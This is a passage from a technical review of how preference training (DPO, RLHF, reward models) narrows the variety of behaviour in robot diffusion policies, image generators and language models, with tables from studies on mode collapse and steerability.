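Longhini and colleagues' remedy gives the robot extra reward for behaving in ways that a second network can tell apart. It works as follows:

1. At the start of each run, the training program draws a code at random, for example a number from 1 to 8, and keeps it for the whole run.
2. A steering network takes the current situation and the code, and chooses the starting noise for the next movement.
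3. A classifier, which sees only the states the robot reaches, guesses the code.
4. The robot earns a bonus that grows with the probability the classifier gave to the correct code.

If $z$ is the code, $s$ the state, $q(z\mid s)$ the classifier's probability for the correct code and $p(z)$ the probability of drawing that code, the total reward is

$$r_{\text{total}}=r_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\big(\log q(z\mid s)-\log p(z)\big)$$

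where $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. Suppose there are four equally likely codes and $\lambda=1$. A classifier that guesses at random gives the correct code a probability of 0.25, so the bonus is 0. If the classifier is certain and right, the bonus is 1.39. If it gives the correct code a probability of only 1%, the bonus is −3.2. A robot that always takes the same route leaves the classifier guessing and earns nothing, so it has to act differently for different codes.

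The average bonus also measures variety without requiring a list of modes. For policies trained on demonstrations with different numbers of goals, Longhini and colleagues measured 0 with one goal (maximum 0), 0.58 with two (maximum 0.69) and 1.06 with four (maximum 1.39).

For the first 200 rounds, the robot earns only the bonus, so that the codes become attached to different behaviours before the task reward can favour one of them. These early runs start short and grow longer, because the beginnings of two routes are easier to keep consistent than whole routes. The task reward then comes in, and the steering network and the classifier have to keep learning. When Longhini and colleagues stopped updating them at this stage in the Lift task, success fell to zero.

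The next table shows how many modes each method covered without and with the remedy. The direct method is the two-round version.

| Task (modes) | Residual | Steering | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift (2) | 1 → 2 | 0.67 → 1.67 | 1 → 1 |
| Avoid (24) | 1 → 7.33 | 2 → 10 | 6.33 → 9.67 |
| Locomotion (4) | not tested | 1 → 3.67 | not tested |
| Kitchen (24) | not tested | 1 → 2.33 | not tested |

These improvements are large, and most of them reduced success only slightly. The exception is the kitchen task, where success was 82% with the remedy and 99% without it. In locomotion, the steering method also kept several goals when the robot had noisy sensors or a locked joint. Simpler bonuses, for randomness or for visiting new states, left the robot with only one goal.

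Many modes still disappeared. In Avoid, the best fine-tuned policy covered 10 of the 20 routes that the reference policy had covered. Direct fine-tuning gained nothing in Lift, and in the kitchen task, one order of doing the chores disappeared in some training runs.

The classifier rewards any visible difference, whether or not it matters. Two codes can lead to the same goal along slightly different paths and still earn the bonus. This may be why residual fine-tuning with four codes covered only three of the four goals in the simulation with a 45-degree rotation. With 8 or 16 codes, it covered all four. Too large a bonus also reduced success, so developers have to tune both the size of the bonus and the number of codes.

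The robot doesn't need the code once training is over. After residual fine-tuning in Lift, Longhini and colleagues removed the steering network and returned to ordinary random noise. The robot still used both sides of the peg by default, with an average success rate of 94% across the two.

### Preference training towards a chosen mode

Vatsa, Xie and Jin (*RoDiF*, 2026) came closest to making the same kind of measurement with preferences. They adapted five tasks from D3IL, the set of simulated tasks that includes Avoid, and chose one mode in each as the preferred one. In Avoid, the preferred mode was passing the obstacles on the left. They collected 20 runs that went left and 20 that went right, and paired every left run with every right run to make 400 comparisons. The labels therefore simulate a judge who always prefers the same mode and considers nothing else. They then fine-tuned diffusion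 policies with a variant of DPO.

| Task | Preferred mode | Share of runs in it, before → after | Success, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Pass on the left | 20% → 88% | 78% → 88% |
| Pushing | Red block to red target | 20% → 68% | 58% → 53% |
| Sorting | Red block, then blue | 23% → 38% | 82% → 84% |
| Aligning | Push the box from inside | 82% → 90% | 5% → 12% |
| Stacking | Red, blue, green | 26% → 52% | 23% → 29% |

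Preference training can thus make an uncommon mode the usual one, with little loss of success and sometimes a gain. It also needs few examples. In Pushing, ten preferred and ten rejected runs raised the preferred mode to 76%.

These figures are less informative about the modes that people did not prefer. In Avoid, the share of runs that went left equalled the success rate, both with clean labels and when Vatsa and colleagues reversed 20% or 30% of the labels. These matches suggest that they counted a side only for runs that reached the finish line. If so, no successful run still went right. CPO, a rival method that includes an imitation term, succeeded in 76% of runs and went left in 69%, so at least 7% of its runs must have succeeded on the right.

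Sorting clearly did not collapse to a single order. Even if every run in the preferred order succeeded, about 46% of all runs must have succeeded in the other order. Stacking has six possible orders, and the figures do not show whether the 48% of runs outside the preferred order were spread over the other five or concentrated in one. Similarly, the figures for Avoid do not show how runs were distributed among the routes within "left" and "right", which each include several of the 24 routes.

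In theory, DPO should have eliminated all these alternatives, because the labels never disagreed. Standard DPO and the new variant did about equally well on clean labels, so the alternatives probably survived because training stopped well short of the optimum. The tasks trained with a smaller β didn't shift more. Vatsa and colleagues used a β of 0.1 for Avoid and Pushing, where the preferred mode gained most, and 0.005 for the other three tasks. Differences in networks and learning rates may explain this.

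Their scoring also rewards collapse, since any run outside the preferred mode counts against the policy and the perfect result is a policy with only that mode. This is reasonable when one user has stated a preference, but it would be a poor way to score a policy meant for many users.

The method is mainly meant to withstand wrong labels, and Vatsa and colleagues list disagreement between annotators as one cause of such labels. It lets the policy ignore a chosen share of the comparisons. In Pushing, the policy kept producing the majority's preferred mode until nearly 45% of the labels were reversed, and it switched to the other mode once more than half were. If the 45% had come from people who sincerely preferred the other mode, the method would have overruled them in the same way.

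### What the KL penalty preserves

The strength of the KL penalty, β, clearly affected how well the robot policies performed, but its effect on the variety of their behaviour is unknown. On the Avoid task with 20% of labels reversed, Vatsa and colleagues found that a β of 1 left the policy stuck in its original behaviour, while a very small β made its movements rough and caused collisions. A β of 0.1 worked best.

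Chen and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained a Push-T policy to avoid one corner of the table, but not in a block-stacking task. For stacking, they trained one policy on comparisons that favoured well-centred blocks and another on comparisons that favoured matching angles. With the first policy, the average final distance between the two blocks' centres fell from 3.9 to 0.9 centimetres. With the second, the average misalignment fell from 33 to 21 degrees. Success rose from 88% to 92% and 96% respectively, presumably because a neater stack is less likely to fall. The effect of the penalty weight was less regular than on Push-T.

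Chen and colleagues did not measure diversity. On Push-T, the annotator objected to pushing from the corner, not to either direction of turning the block. But if turning it one way requires the robot to push from that corner more often, training could unintentionally make that direction rare. Counting clockwise and anticlockwise runs before and after training would show whether this happened.

*Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies* (Shan, Fan and colleagues, 2024) compared a forward KL penalty, a reverse KL penalty and no penalty in a form of DPO for diffusion policies. A computer program supplied the preferences. In a drawer-opening task, the success rate rose by 47% of its original value with the forward penalty, rose by 7% with the reverse penalty and fell by 74% with no penalty. In three simulated walking and running tasks, the forward penalty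 raised scores by 15% to 75%, while the reverse penalty lowered them by 34% to 89%. The reverse penalty did slightly better than the forward one only in a button-pressing task.

This happens because DPO, as described in the previous section, can make both the chosen and rejected outputs less likely as long as the gap between them grows. Shan and colleagues tracked how well the policy reconstructed chosen and rejected movements from noise. With the reverse penalty or none, the policy got worse at reconstructing both, which means it was drifting towards movements that nobody had demonstrated. Their forward penalty, which amounts to continued imitation of the whole dataset, prevents most of this drift.

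A forward penalty could also help preserve rejected modes, but Shan and colleagues weren't aiming to keep several modes and measured only success and scores. They describe the second stage of training as converging on "more narrowly distributed actions" that fit the preferences. In a toy example with several clusters of points, most samples stayed inside the original clusters under the forward penalty, while many fell outside under the reverse penalty. They did not report how many clusters the policy still used.

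### When everything not chosen counts as worse

A preference method can reject good alternatives, as an example from driving shows. In *VL-DPO*, Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026) began with a model that proposes 12 possible paths for a car over the next five seconds. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that can interpret images, picked one as the best for the scene. Each of the other 11 became the rejected option in a DPO comparison, even if it was just as safe and comfortable as the chosen one.

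The choice was often close by human standards. People had rated three paths for each scene from 0 to 10, and Xu and colleagues used these ratings to score the model's proposals. The paths Gemini picked scored 7.30 on average, while those to which the driving model assigned the highest probability scored 7.23.

The full method combined these comparisons with imitation of the path that people rated highest. It raised the score from 7.29 to 8.16 and reduced the average distance from the human path from 3.2 to 2.9 metres. Preference training alone raised the score only to 7.44 and increased the distance from 3.1 to 3.8 metres.

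Xu and colleagues did not measure diversity or report results for different values of β. Their scores give only a hint about variety. Before training, the most central of the 12 paths scored 0.21 points more than the average path. After preference training alone, the difference was 0.08. The paths may have become more alike, or the worst ones may have improved. Measuring the distances between the 12 paths would help distinguish these explanations.

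### The missing measurement

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have counted all the known modes of a robot policy before and after preference training. Developers usually want this training to change what the robot does, so they measure the intended change. For example, *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* (2026) compares four preference methods that all push a policy towards a preferred strategy and away from the alternative.

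*PrefPI* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) plots a policy's runs before and after preference training, and the two sets hardly overlap. In each round, a user selects the runs she likes best, and training shifts the policy towards them. After three rounds of 50 runs, a real robot carried an object at a height of 19.8 centimetres, up from 10.7. The success rate mostly stayed above 90%, although the strongest shifts in simulation reduced success by 20% to 30%.

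The robot had largely stopped taking the old, lower paths by default, but the user had asked for higher ones. The lower paths may also be recoverable, because the method trains one part of the policy on the user's selections and another on all successful runs so far. A setting controls how strongly the selections count, and turning it down to zero should bring back some of the earlier behaviour.

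The Avoid task would suit the missing experiment because its 24 routes are known and Longhini and colleagues' reference policy covered 20 of them. People would compare pairs of successful runs, and researchers would count every route the policy takes before and after preference training at several values of β. The control would be a copy of the policy given only extra imitation training.

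## What happens to image generators and language models

Image generators had trouble keeping their variety years before anyone trained them on preferences. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, consist of two neural networks that train against each other. A generator turns random noise into pictures, and a discriminator estimates the probability that a picture is real. The contest is

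$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\log D(x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

where $G(z)$ is the picture that the generator makes from noise $z$, and $D(x)$ is the discriminator's estimate for picture $x$. The 2014 paper already warned that a generator might turn many different samples of noise into the same picture, and "mode collapse" became the usual name for this failure.

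Suppose half of the real pictures show cats and half show dogs, but the generator makes only cats, all of them convincing. The best discriminator gives each picture a probability $p_{\text{data}}/(p_{\text{data}}+p_G)$ of being real, which is 1/3 for cats and 1 for dogs. The generator now does best by making only dogs. Once the discriminator adjusts, the two probabilities swap, and this cycle can repeat indefinitely. The discriminator's estimate settles at 1/2 for every picture only when the generator makes cats and dogs equally often, and then neither network can improve.

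The ideal solution of GAN training therefore includes every mode, and collapse is a failure to reach it that better training would cure. Under a reward, the best policy may itself have practically one mode, as the formula for the penalised optimum showed, so better training could make the collapse complete. A standard reward model also stays fixed during training, so it keeps giving a popular kind of picture the same high score however common it becomes.

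Diffusion models have largely replaced GANs. They don't require training two networks against each other, but fine-tuning can still make their images less varied. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an essay on gwern.net, describes "the Midjourney look" of one popular image generator and the tendency of some chatbots to avoid writing poems that don't rhyme.

### Preference mode collapse

Chen, Hu and colleagues made the most detailed measurements of this narrowing in images. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, fine-tuned FLUX.1 Dev, a model that turns text prompts into pictures. Their reward model, HPS-v2.1, had learned from people's choices between pictures. They use the name "preference mode collapse" for a convergence on a narrow range of high-scoring pictures, and they built a test called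 DivGenBench to measure it. The test has 800 prompts for each of four qualities:

- Identity: The prompts ask for portraits of people of various ages, ethnicities and features. A face-recognition network measures how similar the faces are on average, so a lower score means more variety.
- Style: The prompts name one of 27 kinds of art, such as Rococo or Pointillism. For each picture, a program finds the closest match in style among real paintings. From the number of different paintings matched, it estimates the share of the collection that the model could match with unlimited attempts, and divides this by the same estimate for a separate set of real paintings.
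- Layout: The prompts ask for a number of objects, such as three boats on a white background. A program compares several pictures made from the same prompt, measures how much the objects' positions overlap, and subtracts the average from 1.
- Tone: The prompts ask for properties such as dim light or muted colours. The score adds up the standard deviations of saturation, brightness and contrast across pictures.

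The table compares the original model with three existing training methods and with D2-Align, the remedy that Chen and colleagues propose. GenEval is a separate test of whether the right objects appear in the picture.

| Model | Reward | Face similarity (lower is more varied) | Style | Layout | Tone | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX before training | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 | 0.663 |
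| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 | 0.522 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 | 0.517 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 | 0.623 |
| D2-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 | 0.636 |

Flow-GRPO reached the highest reward but lost the most variety. Its style coverage fell by three quarters and its range of tones by more than half. When 20 evaluators picked the model that best delivered the requested variety of tones, they chose Flow-GRPO only 7.7% of the time, compared with 26.7% for the original model and 33.7% for D2-Align.

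Most of these prompts ask for the variation explicitly. If a user asks for black and white and the model returns a bright, glossy picture, the problem is deeper than default collapse, because a clear request no longer produces the alternative. Only the layout score measures how pictures vary when the prompt stays the same.

The style and tone scores measure the spread of the pictures but don't check each picture against its prompt, so a model that made dim scenes bright and bright scenes dim could still get a high tone score. The human study and GenEval make it less likely that D2-Align's results come from such mismatches.

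### How the correction works

HPS-v2.1 embeds the picture and the prompt, and its reward is the cosine similarity between the two embeddings. Chen and colleagues noticed that it scores smooth, glossy pictures too highly. In one example, the prompt asked for minimalism, but the picture was oily and overworked. A person rated it low, but the reward was high. Adding the word "realistic" to the prompt before scoring lowered the reward, bringing it closer to the person's rating.

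D2-Align replaces such hand-picked words with a learned vector $b$. If $e$ is the embedding of the prompt, the corrected embedding is

$$e_+=\frac{e+b}{\|e+b\|},\qquad e_-=\frac{e-b}{\|e-b\|},\qquad \tilde e=e_-+\omega\,(e_+-e_-)$$

Chen and colleagues set $\omega$ to 1.5. If we ignore the rescaling to length 1, $\tilde e$ is then $e+2b$. The correction in effect adds a bonus for pictures that lie in the direction of $b$, whatever the prompt.

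In the first stage of training, the program keeps the generator fixed and adjusts $b$ for 3,000 steps to raise the corrected scores of the generator's own pictures. In the second, it keeps $b$ fixed and trains the generator on the corrected reward for 20 steps.

Chen and colleagues say $b$ corrects the reward model's bias, but the first stage doesn't identify which scores are biased and uses no human judgements. The vector may instead capture what FLUX's pictures looked like before training. If so, D2-Align would preserve variety partly by keeping the generator close to its starting point, much as a penalty does.

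The runs being compared also differed greatly in length. DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, the two that collapsed, ran for 300 steps, while SRPO and D2-Align ran for 20 (the steps are not equivalent across methods). But length is unlikely to be the whole explanation. When Chen and colleagues added the learned $b$ to DanceGRPO and left its other settings alone, style coverage rose from 0.130 to 0.205 and tone from 0.259 to 0.437, both above the original model's scores. The uncorrected reward fell from 0.361 to 0.319, only slightly above where FLUX started.

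### Lost styles or a biased reward?

The collapse in these experiments came largely from exploiting a biased reward, and the losses included legitimate styles. As Flow-GRPO's reward rose, its GenEval score fell from 0.663 to 0.517, and its score on a separate predictor of aesthetic appeal fell from 6.42 to 5.89. One would expect these scores to rise too if people really preferred the new pictures. In another human study, evaluators comparing pictures from all five models chose D2-Align's 48.2% of the time, although its reward was lower than those of the two collapsed models.

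Adding a second reward also helped Flow-GRPO. Chen and colleagues used CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches its text. With both rewards, style coverage was 0.133 instead of 0.044, and face similarity returned to about its original level. But DanceGRPO's style coverage got slightly worse, so a second reward doesn't reliably protect every kind of variety.

An accurate reward would probably have prevented most of the loss on prompts that name a style, because a glossy picture is a wrong answer to a request for an ink wash. But it might not have prevented the loss of layouts. Two tennis rackets on a white table can be arranged well in many ways, and if people slightly prefer one, strong optimisation of their true preference could still make the others rare. Chen and colleagues did not test this case. They also did not vary the strength of Flow-GRPO's optional KL penalty, so their results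 don't show how much variety a stronger penalty would have saved.

Researchers have tried other remedies that do not change the reward. *Avoiding mode collapse in diffusion models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning* (2024) reports that images stayed more varied, with no drop in average reward, when each phase of training changed only some of the noise-removal steps.

### Early evidence from language models

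For language models, the first careful comparison isolated the effect of the preference stage. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. One version had only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example replies. Another had supervised fine-tuning followed by RLHF, with a reward model fitted to human comparisons of about 64,000 pairs of summaries.

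Researchers had a language model summarize each of 500 posts 16 times before RLHF and 16 times after. After RLHF, the summaries of a single post were much more alike in wording and in meaning. A third measure, which uses another network to check whether sentences imply or contradict each other, showed no meaningful difference. RLHF may therefore have reduced variety in topic and phrasing more than in the claims the summaries made.

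Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike. The reward model alone can't explain this. When Kirk and colleagues generated 16 summaries for each post with the unchanged supervised model and used the reward model to pick the best, the chosen summaries were at least as varied across posts as the supervised model's ordinary output.

Increasing the KL penalty made the summaries worse and, surprisingly, even less varied. A heavier penalty moves the theoretical optimum closer to the reference policy, so the result probably reflects how training proceeded rather than the objective itself. Kirk and colleagues did not explain the effect. They used a penalty weight of 0.05 elsewhere.

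GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the RLHF summaries to the supervised ones, including on news articles, which the model had not trained on. RLHF also gave better results on general instructions, and early tests there showed no meaningful difference in diversity. Kirk and colleagues suspect that their diversity measures work poorly on long replies. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* later compared the training stages and reports that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect different kinds of diversity.

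### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning, so they could not say how much variety supervised fine-tuning had already removed. Karouzos and colleagues answered that question for Olmo 3. They tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, starting with the base model, which had learned only to continue text. The other versions followed three routes:

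- Think learned to reason in writing before it answers. Its supervised fine-tuning used 2.3 million examples from two other AI models, followed by DPO and then by reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check.
- Instruct answers directly. It started from the supervised Think model and trained on 2.2 million further examples from a wider range of sources, then went through the same two later stages with somewhat different data.
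- RL-Zero applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

The 15 tasks were three kinds of summaries, three sets of programming problems, three sets of mathematics problems, questions that invite common misconceptions, two sets of instructions, story writing, and two sets of conversations that include contested topics. For each prompt, Karouzos and colleagues measured the average distance between the embeddings of the 16 replies. They left out Think's written reasoning, so the figures cover only its final answers. The table shows the average change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

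| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning therefore reduced diversity more than preference training did on both routes. In Think, this was true on every task. On prompts about contested topics, supervised fine-tuning removed 75% of the base model's diversity and DPO removed 3%. In Instruct, the figures were 65% and 11%.

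Preference training still reduced diversity. Instruct had 62% of the original diversity left when DPO began and lost 23 percentage points, more than a third of what remained. Think had 38% left and lost about a tenth of it. DPO was the largest source of Instruct's loss on six of the 15 tasks, including two kinds of news summaries, two sets of mathematics problems and the questions about misconceptions. The news summary results fit what Kirk and colleagues found.

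The order of the stages makes it hard to tell how much variety each one removes by itself. The first stage has the most variety to remove, and Karouzos and colleagues had no model in which DPO was applied directly to the base model. They suggest that DPO had little effect on Think because the chosen and rejected replies in its training data were both close to what the model already tended to write, which would make the updates small.

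They attribute Think's steep early loss to copying only two teacher models. That is plausible, but Instruct and Think differed in more than the number of teachers. Instruct's data included other kinds of tasks and left out the written reasoning, and its training began from a model that had already narrowed. Changing only the number of teachers would be a better test.

The 93% for RL-Zero does not prove that reinforcement learning preserves variety. Its rewards came from checks on answers and instructions rather than from a model of human preferences. Most RL-Zero models also improved little, and a model that has changed little will naturally keep most of its variety. On a set of school mathematics problems, they solved 50% to 61% on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. In a comparison of stories, they only matched the base model.

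### Removed errors and genuine narrowing

To estimate how much of the lost variety consisted of mistakes, Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks with checkable answers and calculated diversity twice, once over all 16 replies ($D_a$) and once over the correct replies only ($D_c$), for prompts with at least two correct replies. If training only removed errors, $D_a$ would fall and $D_c$ would stay the same. The share of genuine narrowing is

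$$\frac{D_c^{\text{base}}-D_c^{\text{trained}}}{D_a^{\text{base}}-D_a^{\text{trained}}}$$

The table's fourth column applies this formula to the averages for the base model and the finished Instruct model. The last column gives the shares that Karouzos and colleagues report in their text. IFEval tests whether models follow instructions with checkable requirements. MBPP and HumanEval are sets of short programming problems.

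| Task | All replies | Correct replies | Genuine, from averages | Genuine, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% | 83% |
| School mathematics | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% | 57–64% |
| Algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% | 57–64% |
| Geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% | 57–64% |
| MBPP | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% | 38% |
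| HumanEval | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% | under 10% |

Nearly all the variety lost on IFEval was among acceptable replies, while on HumanEval it was nearly all errors. Mathematics falls in between. The figures for MBPP conflict. The acceptable share of the lost variety is given as 38%, but the averages give 38% as the share that was errors, so the two shares may have been swapped. If the acceptable share is 62%, MBPP resembles mathematics, and only HumanEval supports the idea that narrowing in programming mostly removes errors.

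HumanEval is weak evidence for this claim. The base model solved only 1.6% of its problems on a single attempt, which leaves few correct programs to compare. A better model also writes two correct programs for harder problems, so the averages before and after training cover different sets of problems.

Even sorting answers perfectly into right and wrong would not show which methods disappeared. A wrong answer can come from a good method with an arithmetic slip, and its disappearance would count as the removal of an error. Two correct answers can also differ only in presentation, and losing one would count as genuine narrowing even though nothing useful was lost.

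The base model's correct answers in mathematics had little variety to lose. By the Vendi score, they amounted to about 1.7 different answers per problem, and the trained models' to between 1.3 and 1.6. Still, the similarity among a model's answers reduces what it can gain from voting among repeated attempts.

Whether programs become more or less varied depends on the measure. Karouzos and colleagues also compared the structure of correct programs by counting shared parts of their syntax. On MBPP, structural variety fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.68 after Instruct's supervised fine-tuning, rose to 0.78 after DPO, and fell back to 0.69 after reinforcement learning. The embedding measure for the same programs fell from 0.098 to 0.059 during DPO. Preference training may have made these programs more varied in structure but more alike in other ways.

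### What the narrowing bought

The finished models were much better than the base model at most tasks. GPT-4.1 mini, an AI judge, preferred Instruct's stories to the base model's 97% of the time and its replies on contested topics 91% of the time. However, the effective number of different stories per prompt fell from 6.9 to 2.6. Instruct is clearly better for readers who want one good story, but it may disappoint a teacher who asks for 16 story ideas for a class.

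These comparisons cover all the training at once. The change from Instruct's supervised version to its DPO version shows the effect of preference training alone. In the table, summary quality is how often the judge preferred a model's summaries to reference summaries, and story and conversation quality is how often it preferred the model's output to the base model's.

| Task | Diversity, before → after DPO | Quality, before → after DPO |
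|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | 0.223 → 0.075 | 20% → 95% preferred |
| Reddit summaries | 0.268 → 0.202 | 72% → 70% preferred |
| Stories | 0.276 → 0.225 | 93% → 97% preferred |
| Contested topics | 0.141 → 0.096 | 84% → 93% preferred |
| School mathematics | 0.105 → 0.141 | 73% → 77% correct |
| Algebra | 0.132 → 0.071 | 56% → 51% correct |
| HumanEval | 0.112 → 0.095 | 63% → 73% correct |

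The relationship between diversity and quality varies by task. News summaries lost two thirds of their diversity but became far better. In algebra, both diversity and accuracy fell, and the correct answers became more alike. In school mathematics, both rose. The diversity of correct answers there rose from 0.098 to 0.137, so the overall increase did not come only from more varied errors.

The results for open-ended tasks depend on which replies the judge scores highly. Instruct's supervised data included replies from GPT-4.1, and a judge from the same family may give higher scores to replies that resemble its own. Some of Instruct's DPO comparisons also came from GPT models, so the DPO stage did not train purely on human preferences.

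On contested topics, a better average reply also makes up for lost variety less well than it does in a news summary. A judge that compares one reply at a time with the base model's would not detect the disappearance of one of the two answers to the woman with the job offer. Karouzos and colleagues note that their measures cannot identify which perspectives a model has lost. Think's replies to these prompts still contradicted one another slightly more often than they agreed, but that could reflect either several points of view or simple inconsistency. All these figures come from ordinary prompts, so they don't show whether a user could get a missing view by asking for it.

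### Similarity across models

Switching to another company's chatbot may not help users much in finding different answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 26,000 queries from real users that could reasonably be answered in many ways, and compared replies from a range of language models. Individual models repeated themselves, and different models gave strikingly similar replies. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that models from different companies sometimes used identical phrases.

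The woman with the job offer might ask three chatbots for advice, get the same answer from each, and mistake the answers for three independent opinions.

Jiang and colleagues compared finished models, so their results don't show how much of the similarity comes from preference training. Companies train on much of the same public text, and they may also train on replies from the same AI models. Both of Olmo 3's main versions learned from the replies of other companies' models. If many developers do this, a loss of variety in a few widely copied models could spread to the rest during supervised fine-tuning, before preference training begins.

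Data from Jiang and colleagues point to a specific weakness in preference training. They gathered 31,250 human judgements, with 25 people rating or comparing each example. Reward models and AI judges matched human ratings less well when people's preferences differed, even though the replies were of comparable overall quality. Several answers are most likely to be legitimate in these cases, and if a reward model scores one of them too low, training will tend to remove it.

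## Whether users can still get the alternative by asking

Most of the narrowing in language models described so far is in what a model writes when the user has not said what she wants. This may do little harm if she can get an alternative by asking. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that recommends a recipe with animal products to a user it knows nothing about. That is a reasonable first guess, provided the assistant switches to vegan recipes once the user says she is vegan.

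This defence depends on steerability, a model's ability to adopt a specified alternative when told to. Steerability is separate from the model's default. A chatbot with a collapsed default might advise everyone to take the job in another city, yet make an excellent case for staying when the woman asks for it. Another chatbot might recommend each option half the time but ignore requests for a particular side, so users couldn't correct it even though its default hasn't collapsed.

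### Training toward one side of a disagreement

Dierking and colleagues tested whether training that narrows a model's default behavior also makes the model harder to steer. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. Each question has two reasonable answers, which represent opposite ends of one of the psychologist Geert Hofstede's six dimensions of cultural difference. The dimensions concern individualism versus collectivism, hierarchy, uncertainty, competition, long-term thinking and indulgence.

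For each dimension, Dierking and colleagues trained one copy of a model toward each end, making 12 copies. They held back every question about work or family, and a third of the rest, for testing. They used supervised fine-tuning to train GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 to copy the favoured answers. They also trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO and Llama-3.1 with RLHF.

A question counted as steerable only if the model followed instructions in both directions. For example, it had to pick the individualist answer when told to put personal autonomy first, and the collectivist answer when told to put the group first. A model that ignores the instructions scores 0%, and one that guesses scores about 25%. An AI judge scored the free-form answers from 1 to 7. The table shows the averages for Llama-3.1. The last column refers to a later round of training, explained below.

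| Measure | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions toward both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Free-form default (4 = balanced, 7 = trained side) | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Free-form answers when told which side to take (4 = ignored, 7 = fully followed) | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

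One-sided training nearly eliminated steerability on multiple-choice questions. The results were almost the same for work and family, topics the training had not covered, so the models had learned to favour a value and not just a set of answers.

The loss was much smaller when the models wrote in their own words. When told to argue for the side that training had opposed, they scored 5.12 on average, down from 6.28 but still clearly on the requested side. The same models almost never picked that side's answer from a list. By the four degrees of erasure described earlier, users could still get the opposing view by asking the models to write an argument for it, but not by asking them to choose from a list.

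The DPO and RLHF results matter more here because supervised fine-tuning isn't preference training. With DPO, the default collapsed almost completely at every penalty weight (β), but steerability stayed above 80% at β = 2 and fell below 25% at β = 0.05. A developer who measured only the default would have missed that the β = 2 model could still serve users on both sides, while the other mostly couldn't.

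RLHF produced the opposite combination. At β = 0.1, the models picked the trained side by default only 57% of the time, up from 50% at the start, but their free-form score for following instructions fell from 6.28 to 4.31, which is close to ignoring the instructions. Stronger optimisation, at β = 0.001, moved the default much further but left the instruction-following score higher, at 5.38.

Some of this loss was probably general damage to the models. At β = 0.1, they put only 13% of next-token probability on the two answer letters, compared with over 90% for the original model. The judge also rejected about three in ten free-form answers as malformed. In this version of RLHF, the reward and the penalty depended only on how the model divided probability between the two answers, so nothing stopped probability from shifting to other text.

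### Cannot or will not

A model might not follow an instruction because it can't identify which answer fits the requested view, or because it can but gives its usual answer anyway. Refusing can be desirable when a request is harmful, but CDEval's questions have two reasonable answers.

To separate these explanations, Dierking and colleagues wrote a recognition test. It uses the same question, two answers and description of a view as the steering test, but asks which answer expresses that view, so the model doesn't have to endorse anything. If the model passes the recognition test but doesn't follow the steering test's instruction, the failure looks like "will not", whereas failing both tests looks like "cannot".

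Most failures were of the "cannot" kind. Recognition and steerability fell together during training, and on questions where recognition failed, steering rarely succeeded.

"Cannot" may be too strong, however. A model that has learned to pick the individualist answer from any such pair would fail the recognition test even if it still understood collectivism. The free-form results suggest this happened to some extent, because models that failed to pick the opposing answer could often still argue for it.

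A second experiment also gives reason to doubt the link between recognition and steerability. Dierking and colleagues repeated the supervised training on survey questions that divide very liberal Democrats from very conservative Republicans. Before training, the model could match answers to both groups (recognition) on only 13% of questions, but it followed instructions to answer as each group (steerability) on 46%. One-sided training raised recognition to 33% and lowered steerability to 31%.

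### What retraining brought back

Dierking and colleagues next took the 12 Llama-3.1 models after one-sided supervised training and trained them only on recognition questions, with the correct answers for both sides and no instructions to adopt a view. After a few updates, both recognition and steerability on the test questions rose above 90%, while the models still picked the originally trained side 90% of the time by default.

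This is good evidence that a developer can keep a strong default and still let users override it. The average hides some exceptions. A model trained toward short-term thinking chose that side by default only 35% of the time after training. One of the 12 models gave valid free-form answers only 21% of the time, and its free-form score excludes the rest. The recognition and steering prompts are also worded similarly, so the models may have learned to respond to the wording rather than regained an understanding of the opposing view.

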